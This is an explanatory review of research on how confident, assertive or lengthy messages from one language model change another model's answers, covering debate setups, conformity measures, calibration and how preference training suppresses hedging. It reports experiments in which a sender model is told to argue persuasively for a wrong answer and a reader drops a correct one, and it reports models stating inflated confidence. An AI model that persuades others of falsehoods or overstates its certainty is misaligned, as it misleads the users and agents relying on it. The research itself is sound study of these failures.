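# How Confident and Assertive Answers Persuade Other Language Models

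## How one model's answer reaches another, and what counts as persuasion

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to text written by other models as well as by people. Developers build systems in which several models work on one problem, and in many of them one model's answer becomes part of the next model's prompt. A model that reads another's answer often drops its own, which sometimes corrects a mistake and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers who study persuasion between models want to know what in the message causes the change. It could be the reasons the message offers, but it could also be an assured tone, a high confidence score or length, which a writer can add to any claim, true or false.

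*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an exchange between two models about which animals' influenza viruses have given rise to most pandemics. The options were pigs, wild birds, bats and humans. One model, the reader, had first answered correctly, as it had for every question kept in the experiment. The other, the sender, was told to assume that the wrong answer, "humans", was correct and to persuade others of it. The sender acknowledged that this "may initially seem counterintuitive", said it would explain "why it makes sense", and made four points, each under its own heading, about how viruses adapt to people and spread among them. The reader went over these points in its reasoning, concluded that what matters is the virus's adaptation to humans and "not just where it originated", and changed its answer to "humans".

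The question was where the viruses originated, but most of the message is about what turns an outbreak into a pandemic. According to the reader's restatement, one of its examples is an H1N1 virus that evolved from birds, which if anything counts against the answer "humans". That example is evidence, meaning a fact that bears on whether the claim is true. A cue is a feature that can change a message's influence without adding evidence for its claim. The cues here are the assured tone, the numbered layout and the length. The sender was instructed to treat the answer it received as true, so it would presumably have sounded just as sure if that answer had been "bats". A single exchange can't show whether the cues or the arguments changed the reader's answer, or whether the answer would have changed without any message.

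### Debate, single reader, judge

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses three copies of one model. Each copy first answers alone. In every later round, it receives the question and all three copies' previous responses, including its own, then states a final answer. All three update at the same time, and the main runs last three rounds. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses five copies and a single round of exposure. Having every model both send and read messages is close to how such systems run in practice, but it gives the experimenter little control over the messages. A confident message may also be correct, or may give the answer that two of the three copies already agree on, so persuasion that had another cause can be attributed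 to its tone.

To control what the reader sees, an experimenter can show a single reader one message, or a fixed set of messages, and record only what that reader does. Zhao and colleagues tell the reader that it is a participant in an experiment. Their prompt contains the question, the options and the sender's text under the label "Participant1", and the reader must reply with a single capital letter. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) write the messages themselves, giving each of six invented peers a common first name and a stock phrase such as "I go with (B)". They keep the reader's first answer in the conversation, whereas Zhao and colleagues leave it out. This difference matters because a reader that can see its earlier answer can defend or retract it. Without that answer, the reader is responding to a question with somebody else's opinion attached, and its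 "switch" is a difference between two separate runs.

A judge model reads messages arguing for rival answers and picks one. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), the judge reads the transcript of a whole debate and names a winner. The judge in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) compares two stances at once and may declare a tie. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also include a version with no opponent, in which a "consultant" argues for one position and answers the judge's questions.

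A judge's choice is not necessarily a switch, because the judge may not have given an answer before reading the messages. Suppose a judge sides with the more confident message on 70 of 100 questions. If it would have given that message's answer on 65 of the 100 without reading anything, the messages account for a net gain of five. A judge can also vote for the less bad of two messages without accepting either. It may also be instructed to consider more than truth. The judge's prompt in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* lists factuality and use of evidence, but also clarity, conciseness and persuasiveness, so a judge that votes for the more polished message may be following its instructions.

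*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compares the two tasks by showing the same model the same opposing answer in two ways. In one, the answer appears as a rebuttal in conversation. In the other, it appears in a single prompt beside the model's original answer, and the model is asked to select the more accurate one. The paper's hypothesis is that models accept the opposing answer more readily in conversation. If that is right, how often models choose an answer as judges cannot be used to measure how often they would switch to it in conversation.

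### Counting what the reader did

The outcome measures use only the reader's first answer (a₀), its final answer (a₁), the answer the sender argued for (s) and the correct answer (t). Suppose a reader answers 100 questions and then, for each one, reads a message that argues for a different answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Reader's first answer | Sender argues for | Questions | Keeps first answer | Ends on sender's answer | Ends on some other answer |
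|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A wrong answer | 60 | 36 | 21 | 3 (all wrong) |
| Wrong | The correct answer | 25 | 12 | 10 | 3 (all wrong) |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 15 | 8 | 6 | 1 (correct) |
| All | | 100 | 56 | 37 | 7 |

Zhao and colleagues define a persuasion rate, a remain rate, and an "other" rate for everything else, including replies with no valid answer. The two revision rates follow Qu and colleagues.

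| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | cases with a₁ ≠ a₀ ÷ all cases | 44/100 = 44% |
| Persuasion rate | cases with a₁ = s ÷ all cases | 37/100 = 37% |
| Remain rate | cases with a₁ = a₀ ÷ all cases | 56/100 = 56% |
| Harmful revision rate | cases with a₀ = t and a₁ ≠ t ÷ cases with a₀ = t | (21 + 3)/60 = 40% |
| Beneficial revision rate | cases with a₀ ≠ t and a₁ = t ÷ cases with a₀ ≠ t | (10 + 1)/40 = 27.5% |

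The persuasion rate compares the reader's final answer with the sender's, while the revision rates compare it with the truth. On three questions, the reader dropped a correct answer for one that nobody had argued for, which counts as harmful revision but not as persuasion. On six others, the reader switched from one wrong answer to the sender's wrong answer, which counts as persuasion but did not change accuracy. Overall, the reader's correct answers fell from 60 to 47.

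The denominators deserve more suspicion than they usually get. In the example, harmful revision looks much more common than beneficial revision, 40% against 27.5%. But on 15 of the 40 questions that the reader first got wrong, the sender did not offer the correct answer either. Leave those out and the beneficial rate is 10/25, or 40%, and the gap is gone. Hao and colleagues restrict their comparison in this way: they count beneficial changes only among wrong agents with at least one correct peer. Zhao and colleagues, on factual questions, keep only cases like those in the top row, where the reader starts out right and the sender argues for a wrong answer. The persuasion rate there is 21/60, or 35%, and every success for the sender is a harm. A study built like that can find out how easily a model lets go of a correct answer, but it has no way of finding out whether the same readiness to move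 would have repaired errors elsewhere. (Signal-detection analysis, which separates a reader's skill at telling good messages from bad ones from its general willingness to agree, needs data on both.)

### What the reader would have done anyway

The 44 switches in the example should not all be counted as effects of the message, because models also change their answers when someone merely asks them again. Part of this is chance, since most systems choose their words with some randomness. The request itself may contribute too, because "are you sure?" often follows a mistake in ordinary writing. In the main experiment of Hao and colleagues, more than a third of answers changed even when no peer was involved. The problem also affects opinions. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), one of the models, a Llama, had its highest share of lasting stance changes in the condition without any persuasion tactic.

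The standard remedy is a reflection control, in which the reader reconsiders the same question for the same number of turns but never sees another model's answer. Batra and colleagues keep the message that opens each round, delete the other agents' responses from it, and report their debate effects as differences from this control. Suppose that in the control the invented reader switches on 18 of the 100 questions, and that on 9 of those it switches to the answer the sender would have argued for. The message then accounts for 44 − 18 = 26 points of switching and 37 − 9 = 28 points of persuasion. The persuasion figure can be larger because a message may also change which answer the reader switches to on questions where it would have switched anyway.

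Hao and colleagues use the control as a filter instead. They set aside every case in which the agent changes its answer on its own, then measure how often it switches to a peer's answer in the remaining cases. If it did so in 26 of the 82 stable cases in the example, the rate would be about 32%. This is a stricter test of any individual switch, but it discards the questions on which the agent was already wavering, where an assured tone may well have its largest effect.

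The control has to resemble the run it is compared with. Hao and colleagues held the first answer fixed and found that a neutral instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%. If an experimenter used the neutral instruction in the control but added the instruction to reconsider alongside the message, they would wrongly attribute the instruction's effect to the sender. Extra text might also change an answer, so Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, add a second baseline with six neutral reminder lines that don't assert an answer, such as a request to review the question carefully.

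### Changing the tone and nothing else

A reflection control measures the effect of the whole message, so it cannot separate the tone from the argument. To do that, an experimenter needs a matched rewrite, which is a pair of messages that make the same claim for the same reasons and differ only in tone or only in length. On the influenza question, one version might read "I think it may be humans, because a pandemic needs a virus that spreads between people", and the other "It is definitely humans, because a pandemic needs a virus that spreads between people". The reader sees each version in a separate run, and the experimenter repeats this over many questions. If the hedged versions persuade in 33% of cases and the assured versions in 41%, the difference of 8 points is the effect of tone. This comparison doesn't need a reflection control, because what the reader would have done alone is the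 same in both runs.

The idea is hard to carry out because a rewrite tends to change more than one thing. Hao and colleagues compare a bare assertion that an answer is correct with a passage that looks like reasoning but does nothing to solve the question. The passage is about 130 tokens longer (tokens are the words or word fragments that models process), so length and the appearance of reasoning change together, as they acknowledge.

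Zhao and colleagues control length more closely. They replace the sender's visible reasoning with meaningless padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion, using exactly as many tokens as the original. With length fixed, any difference in persuasion has to come from the content. In a further experiment, they keep the type of filler fixed and vary its length. They also describe "transsuasion", a task from the benchmark PersuasionBench in which a model rewrites a text to make it more persuasive while preserving its core content. This task is less controlled than the matched rewrite because the model can change tone, length and the order of the points all at once, so if the new text is more persuasive, we can't tell which change mattered.

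### When confidence is worth something

If the assured version does persuade more often, the reader has not necessarily made a mistake. When a sender is usually right when it sounds sure, its tone is evidence that its answer is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on the sender's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if a sender gives 50 answers with 80% confidence and 40 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are correct, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A fully calibrated sender's accuracy matches its confidence at every level it uses.

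Calibration alone does not make confidence useful, though. A sender that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't use that number to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. For "definitely" to count as evidence, the sender must be right more often when it writes the word than when it leaves it out. The influenza sender fails this test because its instructions fixed its tone before it began working on the question.

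"Confidence" can also refer to either stated confidence, which a model reports, or the probability it assigns internally to an answer. Qu and colleagues ask for a stated score from 1, "essentially guessing", to 10, "virtually certain", and do not treat it as a calibrated probability. Hu and Qu measure the internal probability of each option letter. A model may write "virtually certain" about an option to which it assigns a probability only slightly above 50%. In the settings above, a model that receives another model's message sees only the stated confidence.

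## Why models sound certain, and how often they are right when they do

Models are generally right more often when they sound sure, but the link is loose. Part of their tone comes from how developers train them and has little to do with the question.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude-2 and LLaMA-2, using 49 prompts. They searched about 125,000 answers for epistemic markers, which are words or phrases that express certainty ("I'm 100% certain") or doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe"). When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of the answers had a marker. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share to 16%, and explicitly asking for markers raised it to 65%. By default, then, models state their answers flatly, and readers can't tell from the wording which ones are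 guesses.

Across the prompts that asked for reasoning, markers or both, 20% of answers contained a certainty phrase and 14% a doubt phrase. Answers with a certainty phrase were correct 53% of the time and those with a doubt phrase 32%, where blind guessing would give 25%. Models were therefore very poorly calibrated, since they were wrong nearly half the time when they claimed to be certain. The phrases were still informative, because the odds of a correct answer were about 2.4 times as high with a certainty phrase (53 to 47) as with a doubt phrase (32 to 68).

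The 21-point gap may still overstate how much a model's phrasing reveals about its accuracy, because the figures pool nine models. Two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude-Instant, used more doubt phrases than certainty phrases. If they also made more mistakes, some of the gap comes from differences between models, and a reader that already knows which model wrote an answer would learn less from its phrasing.

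### How preference training penalises doubt

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A, with score r_A, to answer B, with score r_B, is

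1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by 2 points, the chance is about 88%. If people mildly dislike some feature of the wording, such as hedging, the reward model can learn that preference. The chatbot then learns to avoid the feature everywhere, including on questions where it would have been a fair warning.

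Zhou and colleagues found that the base and instruction-tuned models in the GPT-3 family produced more doubt phrases than certainty phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite. They found the same reversal between the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2, but the chat version had both instruction tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

They also tested an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project by giving it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those with a certainty phrase 0.82, and those with a doubt phrase −1.86. By the formula above, the 2.68-point gap between the last two corresponds to a predicted chance of about 94% that people would prefer the certain opening.

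The human ratings used to train the reward model show the same bias, but it is much weaker. Doubt phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Certainty phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters marked down doubt but did not favour certainty, and they seem to have preferred plain statements with neither. This fits how the finished models behave. They rarely use either kind of phrase unless prompted to, and then they tend to use certainty phrases, which training penalises less.

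Raters' apparent dislike of doubt may partly be a dislike of wrong answers. Answers that expressed doubt were more often wrong in the question-answering data, and Zhou and colleagues did not limit their comparison of rated texts to pairs of equal accuracy. The reward-model test avoids this problem because its openings contained no answers, but people usually vote on full replies rather than such fragments. Neither test establishes how large the bias is in an ordinary conversation.

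*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) cites research finding that base models assign probabilities that match their accuracy fairly well, and that this calibration gets worse after RLHF. If so, preference training harms the calibration of models' internal probabilities as well as their choice of words.

Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more epistemic markers to the preference data and teaching raters to notice their bias. They also consider swapping the labels on some rated pairs, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

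Counting phrases may also miss much of what makes a text sound sure. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, trained a small Llama model to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts. They examined its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a text. The 25 most assertive texts fell into two groups, which they labelled "emotional" and "logical" with the help of ChatGPT summaries. For each group, they computed a direction in the space of activations and tested how removing it changed the model's predictions. Removing the emotional direction made predictions worse for the emotional texts and for all the less assertive ones, while removing the logical direction mainly affected the logical texts. Expressions of certainty partly overlapped with the logical group but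 had little influence on the predictions.

This evidence is thin, since it comes from 25 texts and one model with a billion parameters. It also concerns how a model rates assertive writing, which may differ from how chatbots produce it. Still, it is a reason to doubt that tone is a single quantity that an experimenter can raise by inserting "definitely".

### What a phrase stands for inside the model

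A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% sure and "I think" whenever it was 50% sure, a reader familiar with that model could learn what each phrase meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets for this kind of consistency.

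They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the same question again several times and checking how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all new answers).

The value of a phrase is the average confidence of all the sentences that contain it. Suppose a model writes "I think" in three sentences, each answering a different question, and then answers each question ten more times. One new answer contradicts the first sentence, three contradict the second, and five contradict the third. The sentences have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so "I think" has a value of 0.7 for that model on that dataset.

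The phrases' values were fairly stable within one dataset. Predicting a model's confidence in new sentences from the phrases it used gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied values from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For several models, a given phrase also had a higher value on datasets where the model was more accurate. A model reading "probably" would therefore need to know how hard the task is for the sender to interpret the word, and that is close to the information the word was supposed to provide.

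The values of different phrases were also close together. Liu and Cohan measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and got results from 0.08 to 0.29. For phrases with an average value of 0.8, a coefficient of 0.2 means a standard deviation of 0.16. Confidence in individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1, so the narrow spread does not mean the models were equally sure of everything. Larger models used each phrase more consistently but distinguished less between phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the lowest coefficient, 0.08.

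For 11 of the 13 models, the ranking of phrases by value was fairly consistent across datasets, with correlations of 0.68 or more. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, most of the correlations fell sharply, for example from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The correlation for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not fall. With most models, a reader can therefore learn much more from whether the sender hedged than from which hedge it chose.

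Repeated sampling has a weakness as a measure of confidence, because a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as fully confident. Liu and Cohan therefore also split the results by correctness. Phrases in wrong answers generally had lower values than phrases in right ones, which is further evidence that the wording tracks accuracy to some extent.

### Scores that are nearly always 100

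In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. A number should be less ambiguous than a word like "probably". They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, running teams of ten copies of the same model on difficult arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The table shows the copies' confidence scores in the first round, before they had seen each other's answers.

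| Model | Scores at exactly 100 | Average score, right answers | Average score, wrong answers | Correlation of score with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 99.1 | 97.6 | 0.083 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 95.6% | 99.6 | 95.0 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 90.5 | 88.9 | 0.024 |

A single copy answering once got between 20% and 57% of the questions right, depending on the model and the benchmark. The copies' scores correlate very weakly with correctness. Even at the highest correlation, they account for less than 3% of the variation in correctness, and Llama's correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten copies gave exactly the same score, so a reader could not have used the scores to choose between them.

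Ministral's figures do contain a small signal. Fewer than one score in twenty was below 100, yet the average for wrong answers was 95.0, so the low scores must have fallen mostly on wrong answers. A score of 100 from this model tells a reader almost nothing, but a lower one is probably a warning worth heeding. (The same asymmetry appears in the phrases, where a hedge carries more information than its absence, given how rarely models hedge unprompted.)

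All three models are small by current standards, and Bertalanič and Fortuna used only one format to request the score. Larger models may well do better, and these correlations should not be generalized to all models.

### Confidence rises during debate

If two debaters read the same arguments and one of them is losing, at least one should become less confident. Prasad and Nguyen tested this with ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each debate had one model on each side of a policy motion. Both wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a rebuttal, then a closing speech. After every speech, each model stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100, after being told to treat the number as a bet in dollars. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups.

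| Set-up | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Two copies that see each other's bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Each debate can have only one winner, so well-calibrated debaters' bets would average 50, however the judges vote. Debaters facing a different model bet an average of 73 before reading anything from their opponent, and 83 by the end. Telling debaters the odds explicitly brought their opening bets down to about 50, but the bets still rose gradually from there.

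Prasad and Nguyen slightly overstate the problem when they call it logically impossible for both sides to be so confident. Each model placed its bet after writing its own latest speech and before reading the opponent's, so the two had different information, and a model that has just made its case has some reason to rate its chances highly. Its bet should still account for a reply of similar quality, particularly in the three set-ups where the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. The finding that average confidence is too high does not depend on the two sides having the same information.

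A bet on winning also differs from confidence in an answer. The debaters argued for sides that the experimenters had assigned, and a side can win a debate on a policy motion without being correct. Some models' private notes didn't match their bets, so the bets may not have reflected how likely the models thought they were to win.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured agents' confidence on tasks with right and wrong answers, which included medical, financial and ethical questions. Most teams had three, five or seven agents. Each agent first answered independently, then saw the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores. Between the first and final rounds, average confidence rose by 10.49 points in debates that ended on a wrong answer, compared with 5.54 points in those that ended on a correct one. Final confidence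 was still higher when the answer was correct, at 93.10 compared with 89.34.

Subtracting the gains from the final scores gives starting scores of roughly 87.6 for the correct debates and 78.9 for the wrong ones. The confidence gap between the two groups therefore shrank from nearly 9 points to less than 4, which makes them harder to tell apart by their final scores alone. The gap may have narrowed partly because the wrong debates started lower and had more room to rise. They also tended to last longer, with 89% going beyond one round, compared with 61% of the correct ones.

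Agents that changed their answers also became more confident, by 10.56 points in debates that ended correctly and 7.42 points in debates that ended wrongly. This difference means that confidence after a switch carried some information about the outcome. But even in debates that ended wrongly, the other agents read the higher scores in later rounds.

These comparisons lack a reflection control, in which models revise their answers alone, so none of them shows that other agents' messages caused the rise. Bertalanič and Fortuna included one, testing three models on two benchmarks. After three rounds, average confidence under debate was between 1.2 points lower and 1.6 points higher than under solitary revision. The scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise, so the result does not rule out an effect of peers in models that start lower. It does suggest that these small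 models would have reported much of their final confidence without a debate. The most extreme case was Ministral on the arithmetic problems, where the copies reported an average confidence of 98.1 after debate and were right 14.4% of the time. After revising alone, they reported 97.9 and were right 37.3% of the time.

Debate made the confidence scores less informative. Right answers had a higher average score than wrong ones in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but the gap was always smaller after debate than after solitary revision. For Qwen on the multiple-choice questions, the gap was 1.4 points after debate and 4.2 after solitary revision. A system that uses stated confidence would do better to record it before the models read one another's answers.

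## Bare assertions and assertive wording

The shortest message a sender can write is an answer with no reason. Any study of tone has to use the effect of this message as its baseline, because confident or doubtful wording can only increase or reduce that effect.

### Answers that nobody signs

Hu and Qu tested whether a bare answer needs a sender to persuade a model. They used six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, read six inserted lines that all asserted the same option, and answered again. In the main condition, that option was whichever wrong one the model had given the highest probability. Hu and Qu kept the option fixed and changed who appeared to assert it.

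| Framing | Typical line | Harmful revision, lines assert a wrong answer | Harmful revision, lines assert the correct answer | Beneficial revision, lines assert the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | "The answer is B." | 66.5% | 25.7% | 63.1% |
| People | "Person 1: The answer is B." | 57.4% | 24.8% | 55.5% |
| Rich peers | "Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is B." | 66.8% | 16.2% | 63.4% |
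| Experts | "Expert 1: The answer is B." | 79.4% | 15.7% | 78.4% |

After a plain request to double-check, models changed 10.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones. The rate was 19.7% after six neutral reminder lines and 66.5% after unsigned text asserting a wrong answer. Hu and Qu conclude that most of what researchers call conformity in models occurs without a speaker. They recommend measuring social influence as the increase over the rate for unsigned text. On that measure, attributing the answer to an expert panel adds 12.9 percentage points, attributing it to rich peers adds almost nothing, and attributing it to people identified only by a number lowers the rate.

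The finding about the text held in several checks. Paraphrasing the six lines left the rate at 65.9%. A single line was also effective in a smaller run with two of the models, so repetition was not essential. When the lines asserted an option that did not exist, such as "(E)" on a question with four options, the rate fell to 15.2%, so most of the effect depends on naming an option that exists. When two of the models answered freely without seeing the options, the rate was 75.4%, but this was only 26.5 points higher than with a plain request to double-check, which already made them drop about half of their correct answers.

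The finding about the speaker is weaker because of the results for correct assertions. When six unsigned lines repeated the correct answer that a model had just given, 25.7% of its answers still became wrong. Some of the harmful revision therefore doesn't depend on which answer the lines assert. Perhaps models treat unexplained text after an answer as a sign that something was wrong. Subtracting this column from the previous one leaves the effect of asserting a wrong answer instead of the right one, which is 40.8 points with no source, 32.6 with people, 50.6 with rich peers and 63.7 with experts. Compared with unsigned text, rich peers add about 10 points and experts about 23. The order is the same when measured by how much probability moved to the asserted wrong option (0.21 with no source, 0.20 with people, 0.29 with rich peers and 0.37 with experts). Unsigned text still produces most of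 the effect, but the speaker seems to matter more than Hu and Qu allow.

Some models also reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. The label "Person 1" lowered harmful revision in Qwen2.5-7B from 91.8% to 60.9% but raised it in Llama-3.1-8B from 68.6% to 77.8%. Even the tag "expert" had little effect by itself. On questions where the models were initially less than 90% confident, it added 1.9 points, and the sentence introducing a panel of expert professors added another 8.8.

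Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the inserted answer as evidence and give it more weight when the context looks like a source of evidence. In a run with two models, they put a short attribution before six identical assertions. Harmful revision was 97.0% with no attribution, 91.5% for "a person", 98.9% for "a retrieved reference" and 52.0% for an unrelated random string. The drop to 52.0% fits their explanation. But the models still gave up a correct answer about half the time after a random string, which a reader weighing the source would have no reason to do.

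### Reconsidering an answer and adopting another's

Hu and Qu's six lines all agree, which is unusual in a real debate. Hao and colleagues instead used disagreements that arose naturally among five copies of GPT-4o. The copies answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. The data were complete for 1,040 of these, which gives 5,200 pairs of a copy and a question. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In the first condition it saw nothing from the other copies, in the second it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

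More than a third of answers changed even without peers, so the share of changes that counts as influence depends heavily on the denominator.

| What happened | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peer information | 1,923 of all 5,200 pairs | 37.0% |
| Changed after seeing the others' answers | 2,436 of all 5,200 pairs | 46.8% |
| Changed after seeing the others' answers, and also when alone | 1,342 of those 2,436 | 55.1% |
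| Kept the answer when alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing the others' answers | 960 of those 2,436 | 39.4% |
| The same 960, among pairs that kept the answer when alone | 960 of 3,277 | 29.3% |
| The same 960, among all pairs | 960 of all 5,200 pairs | 18.5% |

Counting every change after exposure as conformity gives a rate of 46.8%. In 18.5% of pairs, a copy kept its answer when alone and then adopted a peer's. Hao and colleagues' main figure is 29.3%, which estimates how often a bare answer changes the answer of a copy that would otherwise have kept it. In another 487 pairs, the copy kept its answer when it saw only the others' answers and changed it when it also saw their reasoning.

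The 29.3% is approximate because it relies on a single run to decide which copies would have kept their answer when alone. In a separate check on another benchmark, GPT-4o gave different answers to the same question in 22.4% of pairs of identical calls. Some copies that kept their answer when alone would have changed it on another run, and a change that matched a peer's answer by chance would count as adoption. The filter also excludes copies that changed their answer when alone, including those that a peer would have persuaded.

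Copies were much more likely to abandon a right answer when fewer peers shared it. Among copies that were right and had kept their answer when alone, 6.3% adopted a wrong answer when three of their four peers agreed with them, and 68.4% did when none agreed. The messages in this condition contained no tone or reasons, so differences in wording could not have contributed.

Of the 960 adoptions, 295 were switches from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.2% of the time after the copies saw each other's answers and 77.4% after they had reconsidered alone.

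The figures for newer models were quite different. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Among the pairs whose answer did not change, about 22% of DeepSeek's and 39% of Qwen's then switched to a peer's answer. Showing Qwen3-Plus the other copies' answers reduced its changes to 47.8%. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have steadied a model that is very unstable when it reconsiders.

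### Peers that commit to an answer and peers that do not

A peer can also respond without endorsing any option. Qu and colleagues showed four open-weight models responses from six simulated peers. None, two, four or all six of the peers committed to an answer, and the rest used phrases such as "I am not sure". Half of the committed peers gave the correct answer and the other half gave a wrong one. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

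| Peers that commit | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 44.3% | 9.1% | 44.0% | 25.3% |
| Two | 30.1% | 40.9% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Four | 30.0% | 51.4% | 10.9% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Six | 31.4% | 60.2% | 13.2% | 39.4% | 34.9% |

Qu and colleagues describe a graded effect that weakens as more peers commit. The statistical trend holds in the pooled data, but no single model follows it closely. Nearly all of the first rise comes from Qwen, whose switching rose by 22.7 points when two peers committed and then stayed level. Mistral's switching rose mainly when more than two peers committed, while Llama's fell slightly overall.

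Mistral and Llama changed about 44% of their answers after reading six peers who offered no answer. The table doesn't show whether the peers' expressions of doubt caused this or whether the models would have changed as often after simply being asked again. The committed peers were evenly divided, so their figures show how often a model changes its answer when committed peers disagree, not how strongly commitment moves it toward a particular answer.

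This experiment varies whether a peer commits to an answer, but not how assertive its tone is. A peer who writes "I am not sure" gives the reader no answer to adopt. A test of tone would need to compare "I am not sure, but I think it is B" with "It is definitely B".

### Small changes of wording

Two of these papers contain comparisons that come closer to testing tone. In Hu and Qu's, the harmful revision rate was 55.1% when named individuals stated the answer flatly, and 66.8% when the "rich peers", who also had names, used hedged, conversational sentences such as "I think it's B". If anything, the hedged peers were more persuasive. But their sentences were also longer and more varied, and six differently worded statements may look more like six independent opinions, so the difference of nearly 12 points cannot be attributed to hedging.

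Hao and colleagues took a fixed wrong answer and had a single peer present it in four ways. The first gave only the answer, and the second also claimed that it was correct. The third added a generic endorsement that did not address the question, such as "a reasonable and appropriate choice". The fourth gave plausible but wrong reasoning about the question. The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer.

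| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic endorsement | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Claiming that the answer was correct made almost no difference to GPT-4o, with a gap of 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.8 to +6.4). The gap was 14.4 points for Qwen3-Plus, so a bare claim of correctness may well matter to some models. Generic endorsement raised adoption by a further 13.4 points in GPT-4o but lowered it by 12.0 in DeepSeek. The effect on GPT-4o was also unstable. In another run of 500 cases with different materials, generic text raised adoption by only 2 points over the answer alone.

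The levels in this table should not be taken as typical, because Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. They also always listed the correct answer as GPT-4o's previous answer, though it had given that answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 others (39% of the total), its first answer had been the one the peer now proposed, so adopting the peer's answer may have been just a return to its own earlier mistake.

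### Inserted markers of certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests tone far more directly. It introduces EMBER, a benchmark that measures whether epistemic markers, phrases that express certainty or doubt, change the verdicts of judge models. EMBER uses the 20 most common markers of each kind in the model outputs that Zhou and colleagues collected, sampled in proportion to their frequency. GPT-4o added them to existing answers, and human annotators checked the results and corrected any that sounded unnatural. Each answer therefore has plain, certain and doubtful versions that make the same claim.

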